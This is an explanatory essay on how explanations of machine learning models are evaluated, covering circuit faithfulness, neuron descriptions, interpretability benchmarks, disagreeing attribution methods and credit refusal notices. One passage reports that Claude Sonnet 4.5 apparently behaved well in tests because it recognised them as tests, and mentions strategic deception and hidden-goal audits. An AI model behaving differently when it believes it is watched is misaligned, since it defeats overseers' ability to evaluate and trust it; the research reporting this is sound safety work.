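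Completeness was harder to establish. When the researchers removed the three heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, then affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when they searched for sets whose removal would affect the two most differently, they found a gap of 3.09 between their logit differences, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. The model must use something that the circuit leaves out. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

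Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the explanation captures something real about the model, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

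### What replaces a removed component

As with input features, removing a component means replacing its output with something else. The usual choices are zero, the component's average output over many inputs, and its output for one other input.

Suppose a unit outputs 6 for applicants with a missed payment and 4 for everyone else, and half of all applicants have missed a payment. For an applicant with a missed payment, replacing the output with zero changes it by 6, replacing it with the average of 5 changes it by 1, and replacing it with the output for an applicant without a missed payment changes it by 2. Using zero also removes the constant 4, which later parts of the network may depend on. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages keep the information about grammar but remove the information about which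 name is repeated.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They also retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. Its faithfulness score fell when they used values from other sentences instead of averages, and when they replaced heads' outputs at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specifies. The score rose substantially when they removed individual connections instead of whole heads. The version of the test closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies connections at particular words, gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did.

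The score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.3 / 4.1, or about 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 300%) / 2 = 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides large differences between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and that the score for a few sentences was tens of thousands of percent.

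The choice of replacement can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network that other researchers had built directly from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Setting this connection to zero destroys information the network needs, but using its value from another text changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first procedure. Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit defined by zeroing, although the algorithms used values from other texts, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when they were graded against the one defined by values from other texts and adjusted to test individual connections.

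Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of what replaces the removed activations is part of the definition of the task. To study how GPT-2 decides that a name should come next, an engineer needs a replacement that removes that information as well as the information about which name is correct. If the engineer only wants to know how GPT-2 picks the right name, the replacement should preserve the information that a name comes next. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report how they replaced the activations.

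### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Once engineers know which components matter, they still have to describe what each one does. Language models can now write these descriptions for thousands of neurons (single units in a network), so researchers need an automatic way to score them. The most common is a simulation test, which *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes in its original form:

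1. A language model writes a description of the neuron, such as "responds to missed payments".
2. A second model, the simulator, reads only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on new pieces of text.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

*LINE* (2026) uses the same procedure for neurons in image classifiers. Scores are often low. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the original study scored 0.8 or more. A low score may mean that the description is poor, that the simulator used it badly, or that the neuron has no role that a sentence can describe.

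A description of a neuron can score highly even if it omits much of what activates the neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron that is highly active for snow and skiing and less active for dog-like animals. Suppose its activity is 10 on two pictures of snow, 4 on two pictures of dogs and 0 on six others. The description "snow" predicts activity only on the first two pictures, yet its correlation with the real activity is 0.92. An older method, which judges a description by the pictures that activate the neuron most, would miss the dogs altogether.

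Some tests also reward vague descriptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used a language model to compare pairs of descriptions. The model was told that a description should win if any one of its themes fits the example, and not to penalise the other themes. This is fair to neurons with several roles, but a description could win by listing enough themes, even if it isn't much use for predicting the neuron's activity.

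*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that almost all existing tests, including simulation, fit one framework, in which evaluators compare where the neuron is active with where the described concept appears. This comparison doesn't show what the network does with the neuron's output. A neuron could respond perfectly to missed payments even if nothing later in the network uses its output. One remedy is to replace the neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and check whether the network still behaves the same way. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* includes a version of this test, in which the simulator must get both the scale and the pattern of the activity right.

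### Benchmarks for circuits and concepts

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make circuit-finding methods comparable by fixing the tasks, the models and the replacement values. The tasks were indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each input came with an altered version that supplied the replacements. Faithfulness was

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

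where m is the logit difference between the right answers to the original and altered inputs, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. An f of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's behaviour, and 1 means it matches the model.

Since larger circuits tend to be more faithful, they measured f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plotted the results as a curve. A larger area under the curve means a method is better at finding components that help the model answer correctly. A smaller area between the curve and 1, which the table reports, means a method is better at matching the model, including components that work against the right answer, as two heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit do. For a network they trained to contain a known circuit, the last column gives the probability that a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one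 outside it, where 0.5 is guessing.

| How the method ranks connections | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, values from the altered input | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Testing each connection separately | 0.02 | – | 0.28 |

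The best methods were far better than chance, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence of real progress. But testing each connection separately gave the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 and did worse than random ranking at finding the known circuit in a different network. They suggest that the method was too slow to run on enough examples, and that separate tests may not predict the effect of removing several connections together. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ, but they show that a method can do well on faithfulness in one network and fail to find the right circuit in another. Methods that used the altered input also had an advantage on faithfulness, since the benchmark tested circuits in the same way.

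Another part of the benchmark tests whether a network represents a particular concept in a particular place. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. To test this, researchers run the model on 30 + 47, which needs no carrying, and copy the values that supposedly represent the carried digit into its calculation of 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Using a method trained to find these values, researchers got the predicted answer at most 65% of the time from Llama-3.1 and 35% from Gemma-2. The same method reached 99% and 94% when the concept was the answer to a multiple-choice science question. The carrying hypothesis may be only partly right, or the method may have missed where these models store the carried digit.

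Mueller and colleagues also used the benchmark to test sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In these tests, the features corresponded to concepts no better than individual neurons did, although researchers had hoped they would.

A good benchmark score may not hold for slightly different inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which rewording the prompts produced a markedly different circuit for the same behaviour. Famous circuits are also poor tests for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that names the published heads may be remembering them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, lists heads by number and credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues, who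 published the circuit, were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

### Incompatible explanations of the same network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual criteria. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A bank might use XOR to flag applications missing exactly one of two documents. One algorithm checks that at least one document is missing but not both. Another checks whether only the first is missing or only the second is. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

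The network had two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping internal values had exactly the effect each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including perfect matches for both algorithms.

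As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

The 85 circuits are weaker evidence than the swapping test results. Each circuit only had to reproduce the network's output, so some may omit a redundant part and fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test. The swapping test checks the intermediate steps, and two different algorithms passed it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from such small networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in them. Researchers have already encountered the problem by accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model.

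### Judging mechanisms by explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such explanations as philosophers of science suggest choosing between theories. They look for virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three the most important:

- **Simplicity.** The explanation uses few parts or takes little information to state.
- **Fruitfulness.** It predicts data that nobody used to construct it.
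- **Being hard to vary.** Small changes to the explanation make it worse, so its proponents can't easily adjust it to fit awkward results.

They express the last of these as a score,

log(probability of the data if explanation E is true) − complexity of E,

and call E hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. The rule list algorithm CORELS makes a similar trade between errors and the number of rules.

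Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to unify observations. Suppose two refusals each have a probability of 0.5 under an explanation. If the explanation treats them as unrelated, the probability of both is 0.25. If it traces both to one component that is either on or off, the probability of both is 0.5, twice as high. They rate circuits highly for accuracy and testable predictions but poorly for unification, because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time and pay little attention to parts that several circuits share. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

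The most developed way to apply these ideas is a compact proof, in which researchers use the explanation to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the model. A better explanation should give a higher minimum, a shorter calculation, or both. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models this way.

The virtues give researchers reasons to prefer one explanation, but they may not settle the choice. Counting parts and measuring the length of a description can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting a completely different account. Simplicity can also favour the wrong circuit. GPT-2 has backup heads, but the circuit without them was simpler and about as faithful. Only the completeness test gave a reason to prefer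 the larger circuit.

### Judging mechanisms by practical use

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging interpretability research by whether it helps with concrete tasks. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, partly by reducing the error with which they reconstruct a model's activity, but the team couldn't tell what a lower but nonzero error meant. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

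The team's main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging findings by how far they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

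One reader objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that asking for practical results in advance discourages important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Google DeepMind allows curiosity-driven exploration, but asks researchers to limit its duration and then test their findings on an objective task. It also warns against optimising too hard for such a task. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

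A practical test supports an explanation only if success depends on the explanation being right. Subtracting a direction can change a model's behaviour even if nobody knows how the model uses that direction, and the change may be a side effect. Google DeepMind describes a better test of understanding, in which some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. Wang and colleagues' prediction about repeated names also tests understanding, because their explanation implied a specific failure that they could check.

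Méloux and colleagues suggest that people with practical aims may not need a unique explanation. If two accounts of the bank's network both correctly predict that disabling units A and B will end the age penalty, the bank can use either. It would have to choose between them if it later retrained the network and the accounts gave different predictions about whether the penalty could return.

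## Why the field has no agreed metric

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to score explanations, yet many papers that introduce an explanation method use none of them. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced such methods. They found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked convincing, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% tested the method with people. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, about 16, recruited experts in the relevant field. Over the period, the share of papers relying on anecdotes fell, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

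A later count is much lower. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database but identified only 128, or 0.7%, that tested an explanation method with people.

The counts differ mainly because the researchers looked for different things in different papers. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of papers that introduced a method at one of twelve leading conferences, so they could find a user study anywhere in it. Suh and colleagues read a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Their list leaves out "study", so they could miss a paper whose abstract reports a "user study". They also compared their 128 papers with every non-review paper that mentions explainable AI in its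 title or abstract, whether or not it proposes a method.

The 0.7% is therefore better read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people. A more secure finding is that, of the 237 relevant papers that did contain the search terms, 109 (46%) did not test their method with people. Some of these only compared the method's output with labels people had written earlier, and others claimed the method was explainable by design.

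The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several others tested with only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

### Twelve properties that can conflict

Nauta and colleagues argue that explainability is not something an explanation simply has or lacks. They divide it into twelve properties, in three groups:

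| Group | Property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| | Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| | Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this output from the alternatives? |
| | Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it uses? |
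| Presentation | Compactness | How short is it? |
| | Composition | How clearly is it laid out? |
| | Confidence | Does it give a sound estimate of its own certainty or the model's? |
| User | Context | Does it suit this reader's needs? |
| | Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already believes? |
| | Controllability | Can the reader correct it or interact with it? |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence for plausibility.

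Completeness often conflicts with compactness. Suppose the bank can summarise its model f with a 3-question decision tree that agrees with f on 85% of applications, or a 40-question tree that agrees on 97%. To rank the trees by a single number, the bank has to decide how much extra agreement justifies another question. The larger tree gains 12 percentage points for 37 more questions, or about 0.32 points per question. It ranks higher if the bank requires a tenth of a point per question, but lower if the bank requires half a point. Experiments on f can't determine the right figure, because it depends on who uses the explanation. An applicant would probably want the small tree, and a regulator the large one.

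Correctness can conflict with coherence, as the asthma rule showed. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, constructed an extreme case with the Pointing Game, a metric that checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object in the picture. They took a linear model that recognises handwritten digits and changed its weights so that the top left pixel contributed more than any other to the score for every digit. This raised all the scores equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, although the attributions came directly from the model's calculation both times.

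A third property, contrastivity, concerns why the model gave one answer rather than another. The corner pixel adds the same amount to the scores for 7 and 1, so it doesn't explain why the model answered 7 rather than 1. An attribution for the difference between the two scores should therefore leave the pixel out, even though an attribution for the score for 7 alone should include it.

Even two properties of content, such as consistency and correctness, can conflict. One version of consistency requires that two models with the same outputs get the same explanation. But if the models calculate those outputs differently, correct explanations of them will differ, as with the two models that took an applicant's age from different fields.

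Researchers rarely measure enough properties to notice these conflicts. Most papers with a quantitative evaluation cover only one or two properties. In 73 papers, researchers measured exactly one, often coherence, which cannot show whether an explanation is true of the model. Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring as many properties as possible and reporting them separately, for example in a radar chart or a kind of consumer label. This would make the trade-offs visible, but someone would still have to choose between a tree that does well on one property and one that does well on another.

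Researchers also invent new metrics even when they work from a common list of properties. In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) used the list to select existing tests for explanations of time series, then added their own metric, which measures whether the stretches of data that an explanation highlights match the patterns that go with each label in the training data. They had a technical reason, since some of their models read sequences of codes instead of raw measurements. But a faithful explanation could score badly on this metric if the model had learned to use an unusual pattern. Wang and Wang complain that researchers introduced many metrics as by-products of new explanation methods, to demonstrate their own methods' advantages.

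### Four sources of disagreement

Several different problems make it hard to agree on a metric, and they need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the correct explanation | The bank has no record against which to check an attribution of −0.30 for an applicant's balance | Models with planted answers, within their limits |
| People want explanations for different purposes | The applicant wants to know what to change, and an engineer wants to find faults in f | A separate test for each purpose |
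| One word refers to several qualities | "Fidelity" can mean matching f's outputs or describing its reasoning | Saying which quality the metric is for |
| The metric is unreliable | An explanation's score depends heavily on the colour used to fill in missing pixels | Better measurement |

The first problem makes the others harder to resolve. Yona and Greenfeld point out that researchers have no correct saliency maps for ordinary photographs. If they had them, they could discard every metric that failed to rank those maps above incorrect ones.

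Researchers accept different kinds of evidence depending on their purpose. Suh and colleagues call testing with people the "gold standard for explainability claims" and compare an untested explanation method to a drug released without clinical trials, but Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgements of quality out of any measure of faithfulness. The first position is right for claims that people understand an explanation, and the second for claims that the explanation is true of the model.

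Such differences can be hard to notice when papers use the same term for different properties. Nauta and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of a model an explanation covers, while Wang and Wang use it to mean that attributions add up to the model's output. In research on circuits, it means that the circuit and the full model respond similarly when the same parts of both are disabled.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

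Practitioners usually meet another disagreement first, when two explanation methods explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) focused on this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

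The interviewees did not mind if the numbers differed, because 24 of them thought that the values from different methods weren't comparable anyway. They were concerned about differences in which features came out on top, in the order of those features, and in whether a feature counted for or against the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

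number of features in both top-k lists / k.

Suppose one method ranks the refused applicant's top features as balance, income and age, in that order, and another ranks them as income, balance and missed payments. With k = 3, feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement, which also requires a feature to be in the same position, is 0. Feature agreement is 0 with k = 1 and 1 with k = 2. Even the amount of disagreement therefore depends on the choice of measure and k.

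"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" measured agreement between six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. It then asked 24 data scientists which explanation they would rely on when two conflicted. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

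One interviewee described two explanations for the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. They said the model's prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This judgment relies on plausibility, and the less plausible explanation may be the one that is faithful to the model, as the asthma rule was.

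Two methods can also give different explanations without either being wrong. For example, a transparent model might give applicants 3 points for every $1,000 in their account and 1 point for every $1,000 of income. For an applicant with a balance of $4,000 and an income of $50,000, the gradient ranks balance first, with 3 against 1 for income. The gradient multiplied by the input ranks income first, with 50 against 12 for balance. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of another $1,000 and the product measures how many points each feature supplied. Wang and Wang use a linear model to make the same point, and conclude that a metric can fairly evaluate a method only if their goals are compatible.

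Krishna and colleagues hope that principled metrics will help practitioners choose between explanations. For this model, practitioners would have to choose between metrics instead, because the way the evaluator changes the input determines which of the two methods scores better, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. A metric that favours one of these methods already relies on a particular definition of "important". Metrics also give conflicting results for a single explanation. Two faithfulness metrics did so on about half of the written justifications that Dhaini and colleagues tested.

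Another response is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare the bank from explaining two conflicting attributions to a regulator. Agreement wouldn't show that either attribution is correct, though, since two methods can agree because they share a flaw, such as the same badly chosen baseline. Nauta and colleagues therefore count agreement between methods as evidence of coherence, not of correctness.

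### Validity and reliability

A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A valid metric has to be reliable, so researchers can rule out unreliable metrics without knowing any correct explanations.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed tests of reliability from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same person similar marks. They treated each image as an examiner who marks several saliency methods, and asked three questions:

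- Does a metric rank the methods in the same order on every image?
- Do different methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image?
- Do different metrics give correlated scores to the same method's maps?

For the first question they used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement between rankings / disagreement expected by chance).

An α of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking of explanation methods, and 0 means that the rankings are no more consistent than chance. An average score can hide inconsistent rankings. Suppose LIME scores 0.40 on five loan applications and 0.20 on another five, while SHAP scores 0.25 on the first five and 0.31 on the rest. LIME has the higher average, 0.30 against 0.28, but SHAP does better on half of the applications, so the bank cannot tell from the averages which method to use for the next applicant.

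Tomsett and colleagues tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on a network that classified small photographs with 86% accuracy. To score the resulting maps, they replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours, in order of importance or one at a time, and measured the effect on the network's output. They found that details such as the replacement colour could significantly affect the results, that the metrics could be unreliable for individual maps, and that the metrics did not measure the same underlying quality. They chose to study one small network in depth, so the experiment doesn't show how severe these problems are elsewhere.

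A sound metric can still produce inconsistent rankings. If LIME is more faithful for low earners and SHAP for high earners, a perfect metric would rank them differently depending on the applicant's income. Similarly, low correlation between two metrics is a fault only if both are supposed to measure the same thing. If one metric measures whether a missed payment was necessary for a refusal and another measures whether it was sufficient, their scores need not correlate.

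A metric can also be reliable but wrong. Wang and Wang masked pixels in ImageNet photographs, starting with those that Grad-CAM ranked highest, and measured how quickly a network's performance fell. It fell faster when they masked pixels in random order, so a random ranking scored better than Grad-CAM on this metric. This is probably because scattered gaps make a photograph unlike those the network was trained on, as Hooker and colleagues found when they removed pixels at random. Repeating the test on more photographs would make the result more precise but no more valid.

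To test a metric's validity directly, researchers need pairs of explanations in which they know which one is better. Zheng and colleagues, for example, added errors to explanations and checked whether metrics detected them. Shanklin and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues compared how often various metrics rated faithful explanations above random ones. Shanklin and colleagues also quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

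### What "faithful" leaves open

Better measurement would settle the matter if every metric had the same target. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they do not. A faithful explanation accurately represents the model, but before anyone can check its accuracy, they have to know exactly what it claims. An attribution or a rationale doesn't specify this by itself, so every metric has to fill in the gaps. The researchers write faithfulness metrics in a common form:

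faithfulness = A [ ℓ(ω) over comparisons ω drawn from ν ].

ν specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ measures the model's behavior on each one, and A combines the results into a single score. Eight existing metrics have been rewritten in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

Suppose the bank writes, "We refused you because of a missed payment." To score this explanation, an evaluator has to make three choices:

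- **The claim.** The letter might mean that the missed payment was necessary for the refusal or that it was sufficient, the two claims that comprehensiveness and sufficiency test. This choice mostly determines ℓ.
- **The comparisons.** The evaluator could change only the missed payment, or change it together with various other facts. She could also replace it with a clean record or with the record of a typical customer. This is the choice of ν.
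- **The aggregation.** If the explanation is right about 95 altered applications and badly wrong about 5, its average may be excellent. A regulator who needs it to hold every time would look at the worst case. This is the choice of A.

Two metrics can share one design choice and differ in another. For instance, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve measure the drop in score in the same way but use different altered inputs.

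On this view, evaluators should ask which set of choices suits the use of the explanation, rather than which metric is the true measure of faithfulness. They should justify those choices by what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

### Refusal notices in American law

Credit refusals are a good test of this proposal because the law specifies what an explanation is for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to state the "principal reasons" for refusing someone credit. Under the official interpretation of the Act's implementing regulation, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason.

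The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the Act and the official interpretation they rely on remain in force.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons a lender gives an applicant for denying credit. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference customer. The scores are log-odds, a rescaled probability of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

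The law determines some of the choices. It requires lenders to state their reasons partly to discourage discrimination, so a notice that named a harmless factor to conceal the real one would break the rules and defeat that purpose. The notice therefore has to be faithful to the model, even if another explanation would be more persuasive.

The setting also favours a reference customer close to the standard for approval. An applicant wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and the law is also meant to show people where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be close to the approval standard. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger customer, at the 75th percentile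 on every feature.

The choice of comparison customer can change the reason in the letter. Suppose each $1,000 less in savings adds 0.1 to the log-odds and each missed payment adds 0.8. An applicant has $4,000 in savings and two missed payments. If the bank compares her with a customer who just qualifies, with $10,000 and no missed payments, her lower savings add 0.6 and her missed payments add 1.6. If it compares her with a customer who has $40,000 and no missed payments, her lower savings add 3.6 and her missed payments still add 1.6. A bank that states only one reason would cite missed payments in the first case and savings in the second.

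The law doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when an applicant has both. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3.0 | 3.0 |
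| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| High use of available credit | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant scores 3.5 above the threshold for refusal and the figure for her credit use is a clerical error. Correcting that error would get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check the figure. Correcting either late payments or inquiries alone would not be enough.

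Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. Suppose the 4 points apply if an applicant has either a short history or high credit use, and she has both. Improving only one would change nothing, so the ranking would attribute none of this large penalty to either factor. The Shapley shares would still be 2.0 each. An applicant would want to know whether improving one factor would remove the whole penalty or none of it, and she couldn't tell from the Shapley shares because they are the same in both cases.

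The official interpretation doesn't require a particular method or settle which of these rankings to use, and under it, lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Shanklin and colleagues find reasons on both sides. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but pointing applicants to the most consequential corrections better helps them find errors. A lender that uses Shapley shares would have to explain why each factor's share of responsibility should determine what applicants hear first. The case narrows the choice of metric, but more than one option remains, and the researchers leave the choices of assessment and aggregation for later work.

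### Whether the concept is contested or the metrics are noisy

Two other explanations compete with the incomplete-specification argument. One is that people disagree about what faithfulness is, much as they disagree about what fairness is. The other is that everyone is trying to measure the same thing, but the metrics are inaccurate.

Noise can't fully explain why metrics disagree. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three metrics can each favour a different explanation, using scores they calculated exactly. More data would not resolve that disagreement, because the metrics measure different things.

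Noise explains some disagreement. If an evaluator fills gaps with random colours and gets a different ranking each time, averaging over more fillings should stabilise the ranking. If random colours and the average colour lead to different stable rankings, she has to ask whether the two fillings are different attempts at the same comparison or different comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues accept that either could be true, depending on the setting and the method. Their argument therefore still leaves a need for reliability tests, because an evaluator who has chosen the right question also needs a metric that gives consistent results.

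They are less convincing on whether the concept is contested. Their evidence of a shared standard is that all eight metrics score an explanation using the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. But their common form covers only metrics that work this way. They chose the eight from research on feature attributions and rationales, and excluded tests that alter the model itself.

Researchers who study circuits would reject that standard, since two networks can give the same outputs but calculate them differently. No choice of comparisons will reconcile someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the calculation with someone who thinks it need only predict the outputs. Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of dispute as a sign of a contested concept, and limit their conclusion to the explanations they studied. Within those limits, their account fits the evidence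 better than either rival. The concept is probably also contested across explainability research.

Leaving the choice of metric to each setting also carries a risk, because the bank has an interest in the result. It could score its explanations with several metrics, choose the one on which they did best, and probably find a respectable reason for the choice. Picard and colleagues showed how easily this could happen with saliency maps, whose rankings changed with the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting and justifying the choices behind a score. For its report to be credible, the bank would also have to commit to those choices before seeing the scores.
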